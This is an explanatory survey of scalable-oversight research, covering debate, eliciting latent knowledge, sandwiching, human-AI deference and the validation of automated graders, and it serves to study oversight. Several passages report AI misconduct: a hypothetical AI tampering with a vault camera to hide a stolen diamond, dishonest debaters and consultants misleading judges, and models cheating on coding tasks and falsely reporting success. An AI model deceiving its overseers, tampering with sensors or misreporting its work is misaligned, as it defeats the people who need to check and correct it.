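HCH and debate both end with a human answering a small question, which the human can still get wrong. In 2025 Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a way to tolerate such errors. He treats the human as an oracle $H$, which a procedure $M$ can consult but not look inside. $H$'s answers are partly random because people don't always answer the same question the same way. $M$ decides which questions to ask and combines the answers. Running $M$ in full would take too long, so a debate checks only the part in dispute.

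Asking the same question several times deals with random errors but not systematic ones, so $M$ would have to get round those by asking different questions. Irving doesn't assume that anyone knows where the systematic errors are. He assumes only that they are rare:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[H(x) \text{ is wrong}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is a question, $\mu$ says how likely each question is to come up, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 1%.

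He then changes the rules of the debate. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob may replace the human's answers with whatever he likes, as long as the questions affected make up no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only if she has an argument that would survive any set of human errors of that size.

Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions, all equally likely, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Bob can overrule the answers to 100 of them. If Alice needs five particular answers all to be right, he overrules one and wins. If her claim follows from the majority answer to 301 questions and all 301 answers favour her, he can reverse 100, and she still wins by 201 to 100.

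The rule makes it hard to prove claims that depend on a narrow subject. If only 40 of the 10,000 questions bear on Alice's claim, Bob can overrule all 40, and she loses even if the human answered every one correctly. A commenter on the proposal gave an extreme example in which the oracle can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The answers that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of all the possible ones, so Bob can replace them all, and Alice wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Such a standard makes false approval less likely, but it leaves many true claims unproved.

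Bob also can't write out a decision for every possible question in advance. Irving suggests taking a frozen copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each human answer as it comes up. Cliff's memory resets each time, so earlier questions can't influence later decisions. A random sample of questions from $\mu$ shows whether Cliff overrules too many human answers. But Cliff must have worked out much of the debate before it begins, and Irving accepts that this could be very hard.

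### An error rate depends on which questions people get

A 1% human error rate means little unless we know which questions people were asked. Suppose people are reliably wrong on 1% of a million everyday questions, which is 10,000 questions. Debaters trained to win may learn to steer towards those questions, and the same people could then be wrong in every debate.

Irving therefore distinguishes the natural distribution (the questions people normally face) from the distribution that trained debaters produce. Developers can observe the debaters' distribution by recording which questions they end up asking. They may not be able to describe the natural distribution precisely, but people have far more practice with everyday questions, so a low error rate is easier to believe there.

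Christiano had described an extreme form of this problem in his essay for Arbital. He considered training a machine to predict a person's considered answers to random strings of text. Nearly all such strings are meaningless, so the machine could be right 99.999% of the time and wrong on every question that made sense. He proposed having the machine also predict which questions would come up in real use, and training it on those.

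Wei Dai asked how anyone could find the value of $\varepsilon$. Measuring a person's error rate requires the right answers, and people would need debate most on questions where nobody has them. Irving replied that for some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time will give better answers, and that comparing those with the ordinary answers gives an idea of $\varepsilon$, provided $\mu$ is known. Alternatively, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system can no longer do useful work, then lower it slightly, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

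The first reply works for errors that come from haste or missing knowledge, but not for errors that the larger team shares. In 1980, for example, a family doctor and a panel of specialists would both have blamed ulcers on stress and acid, so comparing them would have suggested that both were right. Under the second reply, $\varepsilon$ depends on how much caution the developer can tolerate, which may be less than people's mistakes require.

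Dai also worried that in debate, people would face questions unlike any they had considered before, which they would need a great deal of slow philosophical thought to answer sensibly. Irving hopes that debaters could at least show when this has happened. Physicists knew the range of speeds and sizes over which they had tested Newton's theory, even before they had a better one. Similarly, a debater might persuade a judge that a question lies outside the range where human judgement has proved reliable. The right verdict would then be that nobody knows. This would improve safety but be of little use to someone who needs an answer.

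### A careful judge with misleading evidence

A judge who reasons perfectly can still be wrong if the evidence is incomplete. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI considers many sequences of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the sequence with the highest predicted rating.

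Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The video would look perfect, so a judge who studied it for a century would approve. All 34 copies of Hugh would approve too, because they would be watching the same video.

The paper recommends having many independent sensors, which would help. But a sufficiently capable AI might get round all of them, and its designers would be competing with their own security system. Christiano and colleagues want to use what the AI already knows. To predict that a camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the AI must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. They call such information, which the AI has but its users lack, "latent knowledge".

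The obvious approach is to train a second part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would supply the right answers for simple scenes that they fully understand, in the hope that the reporter would also answer truthfully about complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues show why this might fail. A reporter that translates what the AI knows into plain language would give the right answers in the simple scenes, but so would one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two would differ only when the video is misleading, and the training examples contain no such scenes because people can't label them reliably.

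Mistakes in the labels would make training more likely to produce the second kind of reporter. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and mislabel 50 because the video misleads them. The truthful reporter gives different answers from those 50 labels and scores 99.5%. The reporter that predicts people's beliefs reproduces the mistakes and scores 100%.

A developer could define the correct answer as what a careful person would say if they knew everything the AI knows. That definition gives the right answer about the stolen diamond, but applying it requires a way to get the information out of the AI. Shemmer makes a similar point about Railton's informed self, whose advice can only be as good as what it could reliably convey to the person it advises. In the ibuprofen example, the missing evidence was a blood test that a pharmacist could request and read, but in the vault example the evidence is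 inside the AI, and the training examples can't show whether the reporter is passing it on.

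## Approximating an idealised judge with real ones

No developer can hire a judge with unlimited time or stage a perfect debate, but ordinary judges can get help from AI models. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for help that keeps working as models become more capable than the people who judge them. Researchers can measure whether a given kind of help makes judges more accurate, but only when somebody already knows the right answers.

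### Testing the help on questions that experts can answer

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test design called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people use the model to get the best answers they can, without asking the experts or reading anything the experts have written. The experts then mark the results. If people score 50% alone and 80% with the model's help, and experts score 90%, the help has closed three-quarters of the gap between ordinary people and experts.

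In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Some questions came from MMLU and others from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the whole story.

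| | People alone | Model alone | People with the model | Experts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2% | 57.2–65.6% | 75.4% | 90.0% |
| QuALITY, five minutes | 48.6% | 59.2–66.9% | 76.8% | 93.5% |

The model's own score depended on how the researchers prompted it. Its help closed 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. The test was small. The researchers excluded one person from each group for outscoring the model unaided, which left only four people per set of questions. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which judges in real use do not, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked.

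Sandwiching can validate help only where a trusted expert standard already exists. If the experts' answer key is wrong and the help leads a judge to the right answer, the test marks that answer as wrong. Developers also want help most on questions that experts can't settle, where nobody can mark the results. Success on questions that experts can answer is encouraging, but relying on the same help for unsettled ones is an extrapolation.

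### Critiques, debates and smaller questions

The simplest kind of help is a critique. One model answers the question, another looks for mistakes in the answer, and the judge checks the objections before giving a verdict. In the ibuprofen example, a critic might write that the chatbot never asked about kidney disease, and a labeller could look up why that matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier work in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their answers were harder to criticise.

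In a debate, two models defend opposite answers. In a typical experiment, each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's, both reply over two more rounds, and the judge then picks an answer based on the whole transcript. In the theory of debate, by contrast, the judge only has to settle one small point at the end.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model. They typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, to imitate an adviser the judge can't trust. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are in much the same position as that judge when they decide whether to accept one chatbot's answer.

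Judges can also break a question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the results, as the copies of Hugh do in HCH. Bowman's participants found a small version of this useful. They exposed inconsistencies in the model's reasoning by asking about each multiple-choice option as a separate true-or-false question and clearing the conversation in between.

### Debates about a text that the judge cannot read

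In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people stand in for future AI systems. Members of New York University's debating team and other participants argued over QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories. The judges couldn't read the stories and saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. They chose the correct answer of two 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate an opponent who has read the story can quote it.

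When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy (78% against 80%). GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges at the time. They were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

A few months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit from AI debaters. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, selecting for persuasiveness raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. This fits the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when both sides can quote the text. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest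 debater could make up a different story.

Part of the benefit in these trials may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passage, rather than from judges reasoning better. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, helped separate these effects by testing AI judges on nine tasks. When judges couldn't see the source text, all but the weakest did better with debate than without help, but judges who could read the text did better still. On mathematics, science and logic tasks, where judges had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over answering alone. Developers who can give judges the source document should try that before debate.

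Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen. In consultancies, judges tended to accept the model's choice whether it was right or wrong. In debates, they rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected a few more right ones.

### Trials with stronger models

More recent trials have tested whether debate can correct beliefs that people already hold. Judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) assessed claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and consultant. Participants chose between two claims about a scientific or technological development, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the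 participants to start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

| Trial with human judges | Subject | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | unseen story | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | unseen story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | COVID-19 | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
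| Carro and colleagues | science and technology | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Debate beat consultancy in all four trials, but the last result is weaker than it looks. The group that read debates started at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and some of its rise to 58% may only reflect a low starting score that was due to chance. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, too few for 58% to be clearly better than guessing. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and across all three groups accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is a more believable estimate of the benefit. Carro and colleagues also wrote the claims themselves and had no subject experts check them, which weakens the answer key.

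Combining several people's verdicts helped more than having them talk. When the researchers combined participants' answers after the debate and weighted them by confidence, the groups were right 65% of the time. Discussion barely changed accuracy, which was 62% instead of 63%. The retina specialists in the eye study gained from discussion because one could point out a mark the others had overlooked, but these participants had all read the same debate.

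The results for AI judges were mixed. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew most of the facts already.

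Elasky and colleagues found a more specific explanation using programming problems and visual puzzles with definite answers. They let the consultant defend its own answer instead of assigning it a wrong one. Adding a critic that could agree or disagree with that answer improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Judges also checked answers less when there was a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with a critic.

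Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can easily check both conditions before running debates. A single critique also worked about as well as a full debate. For very weak judges, cooperation between the models may work better than either. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their differences, and the weakest AI judges did 6.3% better than with debate, while stronger ones did about 3% worse.

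### Did the judges supervise the model or defer to it?

A person and a model working together can outperform either one alone without anyone catching a mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that this explains part of Bowman's MMLU result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

The published scores fit this explanation well. Suppose participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest. They would score 57% alone, as they did. If they instead took the model's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right on 57% of those questions too, they would score about 76%, close to their actual score of 75.4%.

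Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. This is only suggestive evidence that conversing with the model reduces accuracy, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if the conversation helps.

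On QuALITY, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy. Few people know anything about a story they haven't had time to read, and the same calculation predicts 72%, less than the 76.8% participants achieved. Participants reported asking the model for quotations and finding them in the text, so some of that gain probably came from checking.

Having a person answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest stops working as models improve. Once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, the person never corrects it, and the team is only as accurate as the model alone.

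Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own using two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. In the smaller one, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy alone.

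In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they gave a first opinion, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They were told that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer, which was a way of breaking the task into parts.

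The freelancers with the extra questions were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although their confidence rose more for the right ones. For the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson to the right answer.

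Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. Some increase would be reasonable even without bias. If 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer one time in five, and wrongly cast doubt on a right answer one time in fifty, then finding nothing should raise confidence in the answer from 75% to about 79%. But some participants treated an unsuccessful search almost as proof. One who found nothing against a wrong answer wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

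### The case for debate after these results

Defenders of assisted judging can reply that Recchia and colleagues tested weak forms of help. In the main experiment, nobody argued against GPT-4, which also suggested how to look for its own mistakes. In Carro's trial, an opponent argued against each false claim, and people corrected their beliefs. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods.

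The comparison with simply accepting the model's answers also assumes that the model is well-meaning. Accepting every answer scores 75% if the model is honestly mistaken a quarter of the time, but 0% on questions where it deliberately misleads. Judges need a method that still works then, which is why researchers make debaters and consultants argue for false answers. On this view, the most relevant result is that an opposing debater makes judges harder to fool.

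This is a good defence of debate as a safeguard, but the judges' verdicts are still a poor standard of correctness. Carro's participants were right about 59% of the time after reading debates, whereas Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, was right about 85% of the time on its own. A developer who wanted correct labels for those claims, and had no reason to distrust Sonnet, would have got many more of them by asking it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public trial in which human judges with such help had beaten the advice of a leading model that chose its own answer. Carro's trial doesn't test this, because the researchers chose which claims the consultant defended. Elasky's experiments make the fairer comparison, but only with AI judges.

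### When human judgement is systematically flawed

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute apply these worries to AI safety research. Some developers hope AI systems will do much of the work of showing that the next, more capable system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

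They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear test of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, like saying whether a photograph contains a bus, but others are hard, like deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. If people make consistent errors in judging such a task, an AI trained on their verdicts will learn the same errors, and later reviewers are unlikely to notice them.

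A safety assessment also has to combine many pieces of evidence whose errors may be related. Suppose a team initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the AI is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of hidden goals falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how the AI works, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and the results would look equally good whether or not the AI had hidden goals. The chance of hidden goals is then about 9%, even though nobody made a mistake in any of the ten papers.

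Debate and decomposition can help a judge check each paper, but the judge still has to estimate how far the papers depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues also call it an open question how often the smaller parts of a fuzzy research task are easier to judge than the whole.

There is good evidence that AI systems produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But researchers caught these failures easily, because no honest attempt could succeed. *ScientistCrew* (2026) is closer to the worry about research. People audited five AI-written papers by hand and found that the numbers were almost always right, but some claims still went beyond the evidence. One abstract generalised about linear classifiers although the study had run only one,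 and the system's own check had marked a similar claim as supported. Bowkis and colleagues would expect this kind of mistake in judging what a result means, but five papers is a very small sample, and the human auditors did notice the mistake.

The premise that people misjudge research also has support, mostly from history. Bowkis and colleagues point to the 19th-century physicists who believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Such cases show that whole fields can be wrong, but not how often safety researchers are. There is stronger evidence that AI errors are correlated, since Kohli's nine models were worth only about two independent votes. But that result came from short questions with fixed answers, and errors in AI-written research papers could be more or less correlated.

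The claim that AI mistakes in research will be harder to spot than human ones is mostly conjecture. Training on human approval plausibly leaves the errors that reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues give no measurements of this for safety research. Some evidence points the other way. In the study of reviews of scientific papers, when one scientist rejected a criticism, a second was much more likely to agree with the rejection if an AI had written the criticism than if a person had. The claim that AIs will make arguments no human can follow is a prediction about future systems.

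However, the conclusion would still hold if people had written the ten papers, because the papers would mislead a team just as badly. Bowkis and colleagues are especially concerned because a safety team might discover its mistake only after releasing a dangerous system, whereas other sciences can often correct such mistakes through later experiments.

### What a developer can learn from a successful trial

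A successful trial shows that a particular kind of help made particular judges more accurate on questions with a trusted answer key. A developer can reasonably use the same help on similar questions, with similar judges and models, but needs a new trial for harder questions or a more persuasive model. For research questions, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed projects whose results became known only after the model's training ended, so that neither the model nor the judges need to have seen the answer.

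Overall accuracy can rise while supervision gets worse. In an invented trial, labellers judge 200 chatbot replies, of which pharmacists have found 160 correct and 40 wrong:

| | Labellers alone | Labellers with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies accepted | 120 of 160 | 155 of 160 |
| Wrong replies rejected | 20 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 81.5% |

The help raised the labellers' accuracy by 11.5 points, but they accepted 80% of the wrong replies, up from half. They would have scored 80% by accepting every reply. A developer should therefore report accuracy separately for right and wrong replies, and compare overall accuracy with the score judges would get by accepting everything.

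Judges' confidence also needs to be checked against whether they were right. If help raises confidence by about as much on wrong answers as on right ones, it is persuading judges without informing them. In the COVID-19 trial, consultancy tended to raise confidence whether or not the judge was right. Very high confidence needs a separate check, because in Bowman's experiment the group answers that reached the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Confidence can still help in choosing which answers to recheck. When Khan's judges were at least 75% confident after a debate, as they were on about two-thirds of the questions, they were right 94% of the time.

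Growing agreement among judges is also a poor sign of accuracy when they have all read the same guidance. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small trial in which four reviewers rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after seeing the same AI critique of it. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may just have moved all four reviewers towards its assessment.

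A developer can learn more by reading judges' written reasons. "I found nothing against it" is weak support for an answer unless the judge looked where a mistake would have shown up. A developer can also plant errors in the help given to judges and see how they respond, as Dong and colleagues did with teaching videos. Their experts rated how far they agreed with each AI score, and a planted error got a lower rating than a correct score 77% of the time. Asking for such ratings and rechecking the lowest-rated items first can therefore help find errors.

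## Checking an automated grader against human verdicts

Human judges are too slow to score every output of every new model, even with help, so most developers eventually use an automated grader. They usually check it first by having people and the grader score the same sample of outputs. They then compare how often the grader agrees with people with how often people agree with one another. If the two rates are close, the grader scores the remaining outputs without human judges.

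Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure in *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial advice. It has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, written by professionals in those fields. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points. For 101 tasks, two experts and three candidate graders judged which criteria the replies from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met.

| Judge | Average Cohen's kappa with the experts |
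|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.589 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it cost less, and used it to grade 20 models. It was as good as an expert by the usual test, but that test has limits. If replies met half the criteria, a kappa of 0.6 would mean that two judges disagreed on one criterion in five. Kappa also gives mistakes on one-point and ten-point criteria the same weight. Because it pools both models' replies, it can't show whether o4-mini was more lenient towards GPT-5, which comes from the same company.

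### Does matching people mean being right?

The procedure assumes that if a grader agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, it is about as likely to be right as they are. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this holds if the people are equally accurate and better than chance, and if all mistakes, including the grader's, are independent. The assumption can fail badly when people make the same mistakes.

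Suppose two experts judge 100 replies. Both are right on 70, both make the same mistake on 10, and each is wrong alone on another 10, so they agree on 80. A grader that was right on all 100 would also agree with each expert on 80. A grader that repeated the 10 shared mistakes and made 10 more on replies that both experts had judged correctly would agree with each expert on 80 too. A grader that repeated the shared mistakes and made no others would agree with each expert on 90, so it would look better than the perfect one.

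Shared mistakes matter less when the developer wants to know what people think, such as whether clients would find a letter polite. But many of PRBench's criteria concern legal and financial accuracy, which two experts can both get wrong.

The comparison also gets easier to pass as people get worse at the task. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a test of whether models hold their position or capitulate under attack, reports a kappa of only 0.395 between two people on 30 items. The grader's kappa against people on the same items was 0.405 to 0.469. The paper attributes most of the error to ambiguous labels rather than the grader. This may be true, since most disagreements were about partial capitulation, but 30 items are too few to establish it. Verdicts from two people who agree this little are also a weak standard for measuring the accuracy of a person or a grader.

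### How pooled labels flatter a grader

He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that many studies evaluate graders and people differently. These studies compare the grader with a pooled label, such as the median of several people's ratings, but compare people with one another individually. Pooling removes many individual mistakes, so the grader has an easier target to match.

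In this invented example, three people and a grader judge six replies:

| Reply | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| B | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| C | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| D | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| E | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| F | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |

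Comparing three raters in pairs on six replies gives 18 comparisons, and the raters agree in 14 of them (78%). The grader matches the majority verdict on five of the six replies (83%), so it appears to do better than the raters, even though it passed a reply that all three failed.

A fairer test is to set aside each rater in turn and use the other two as the reference wherever they agree, which gives 14 comparisons. The rater set aside matches the other two in 12 of them (86%), now ahead of the grader, which matches them in 11 (79%).

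He and colleagues call this kind of reference a matched baseline. They compare each rater with the median of all the others, which works best with at least four raters. They applied it to three earlier studies in which models rated summaries of code, the readability of code, and commit messages (programmers' notes on what they changed and why). These are some of the results, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

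| What the judges rated | Best grader against pooled label | People against one another | Each person against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| How well a message explains the reason for a change | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, for the half of the messages that people disputed most | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

In all three rows, the grader appears to beat people if the last column is ignored. On the disputed messages it is still slightly ahead, but the margin could be due to chance. The readability gap could also be due to chance, since that study had only 124 pieces of code. Over all items, the best grader from each original study scored below the matched baseline in all nine of He and colleagues' comparisons.

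Selecting disputed items also distorts the comparison. On the code summaries that people disputed most, GPT-4-turbo still led people by 0.43 with a matched baseline. But those summaries were selected because the raters happened to disagree, which lowers any measure of agreement between them. He and colleagues therefore put a person in the grader's place and used the other two raters to pick the disputed summaries. The person led by 0.39 to 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 to 0.30 under the same conditions. The model's apparent superiority came largely from how the researchers had chosen the items.

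Newer graders did no better overall. On the reasons for a change, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 to 0.64, below the original GPT-4. One system in which several AI agents negotiate a score beat the baseline for readability, scoring 0.52 against 0.40. Neither result shows which models are better judges of code. Nine computer science students provided the reference for readability, so a model that noticed a real problem they had missed would lose marks. Where several ratings are defensible, the response sets that Guerdan and colleagues recommend would make a better reference than a median.

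### Graders that miss bad outputs

Even a fair agreement figure doesn't show which kind of mistake a grader makes. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and had each model judge all the feedback. Human experts marked each piece of feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid items. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

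Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the graders' overall accuracy looked good. Suppose a grader accepts 96% of good outputs and 75% of bad ones, and scores 1,000 outputs:

| | 90% of outputs are good | 50% of outputs are good |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 864 of 900 | 480 of 500 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 75 of 100 | 375 of 500 |
| Grader's accuracy | 88.9% | 60.5% |
| Share of outputs the grader accepts | 93.9% | 85.5% |
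| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The 88.9% agreement in the first column is lower than the 90% a grader would get by accepting every answer. Kappa is low in both columns, which would have warned a developer who reported it. The grader also understates differences between models. If one model is right 90% of the time and another 50%, their scores differ by 8.4 points instead of 40.

A developer who knows both acceptance rates can correct the score. If $t$ is the share of good outputs that the grader accepts, $f$ the share of bad ones, and $g$ the true share of good outputs, the grader accepts a share

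$$P = g\,t + (1-g)f, \quad \text{so} \quad g = \frac{P-f}{t-f}$$

With the figures in the first column, $g$ is (0.939 − 0.75) / 0.21, or 90%. Because the denominator is small, an error of one percentage point in $P$ moves the estimate by nearly five points. The correction also works only if both rates are the same for the new model as for the models on which the developer measured them.

Jain and colleagues fitted a version of this formula to all 14 graders at once. When they used five models with human labels to predict the sixth, the estimated share of valid feedback was off by 1.2 points on average. The worst single grader was off by 17.6 points for one model. After the researchers repaired many missing verdicts, a majority vote of the 14 was off by up to 4.8 points. Rejecting any item that at least four graders rejected reduced the maximum error to 2.8 points. Guessing 93% for every model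 would have been off by at most 6.5 points. The majority vote did poorly because graders share mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer as another grader on 73 of that grader's 84 most confident errors.

Automated graders can be stricter than people. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compares a grader with a person on 521 parts of bibliographic references. They disagreed on 102, mostly because the grader was stricter. For example, the person counted related types of publication as a partial match and the grader did not. A developer therefore has to measure both acceptance rates for each task instead of assuming that the grader is too lenient or too strict.

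Mistakes in the human labels distort both rates. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a developer who treats such labels as true measures how often the grader agrees with the annotator rather than how often it is right. Suppose the grader in the table accepts 75 of 100 bad outputs, and the labellers wrongly accept 40 of those 75 but correctly reject the other 60 bad outputs. The developer will count only 60 bad outputs, of which the grader rejected 25, so the grader will seem to catch 42% of bad outputs when it catches 25%. The study gives a way to correct for the labellers' mistakes if the developer knows their error rates. But the correction assumes that, among outputs with the same correct verdict, the labellers' mistakes are independent of the grader's. That is false in this example, because the labellers wrongly accept only outputs that the grader also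 accepts.

### How many human labels can a grader save?

Developers can also correct a grader's average directly. Suppose it accepts 94% of 10,000 replies. People label a random 200 of these and accept 89%, while the grader accepts 93% of the same 200. The grader is four points too lenient on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the replies is 90%. This removes the bias on average, but the four-point correction is estimated from only 200 human labels and may be quite inaccurate.

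Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much such methods can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones, then $n$ human labels combined with unlimited grader verdicts are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without the grader. They then showed that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the grader's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's outputs are. In that case the grader can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

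To see why, suppose a new model gives 100 bad replies in every 1,000 and the grader makes 100 mistakes in judging them. With the grader, people have to estimate how common its mistakes are instead of how common bad replies are, which is no easier because the two are equally common. Combining the two estimates with the right weights still helps somewhat. In the best case, the grader rejects all 100 bad replies and 100 good ones. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 1,000 human labels give as precise an estimate as 1,800 would without the grader. For the lenient grader in the earlier table, $\rho^2$ is only 0.07, so 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,075.

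The theorem matters most for the newest models, which are often better than the grader. It assumes that the human labels are correct, that people label a random sample, and that the developer wants an unbiased estimate and doesn't model which questions are harder to grade. Sampling each kind of question separately might do a little better, but it rarely beat the factor of two in Dorner and colleagues' experiments with strong models.

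A grader that is much more accurate than the model can save far more. If it makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20. Such accuracy is realistic when checking is much easier than answering, for example when the grader only has to check whether a reply mentions a particular danger sign. In tests on MMLU and on chatbot conversations, the saving stayed below a factor of 2 except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one.

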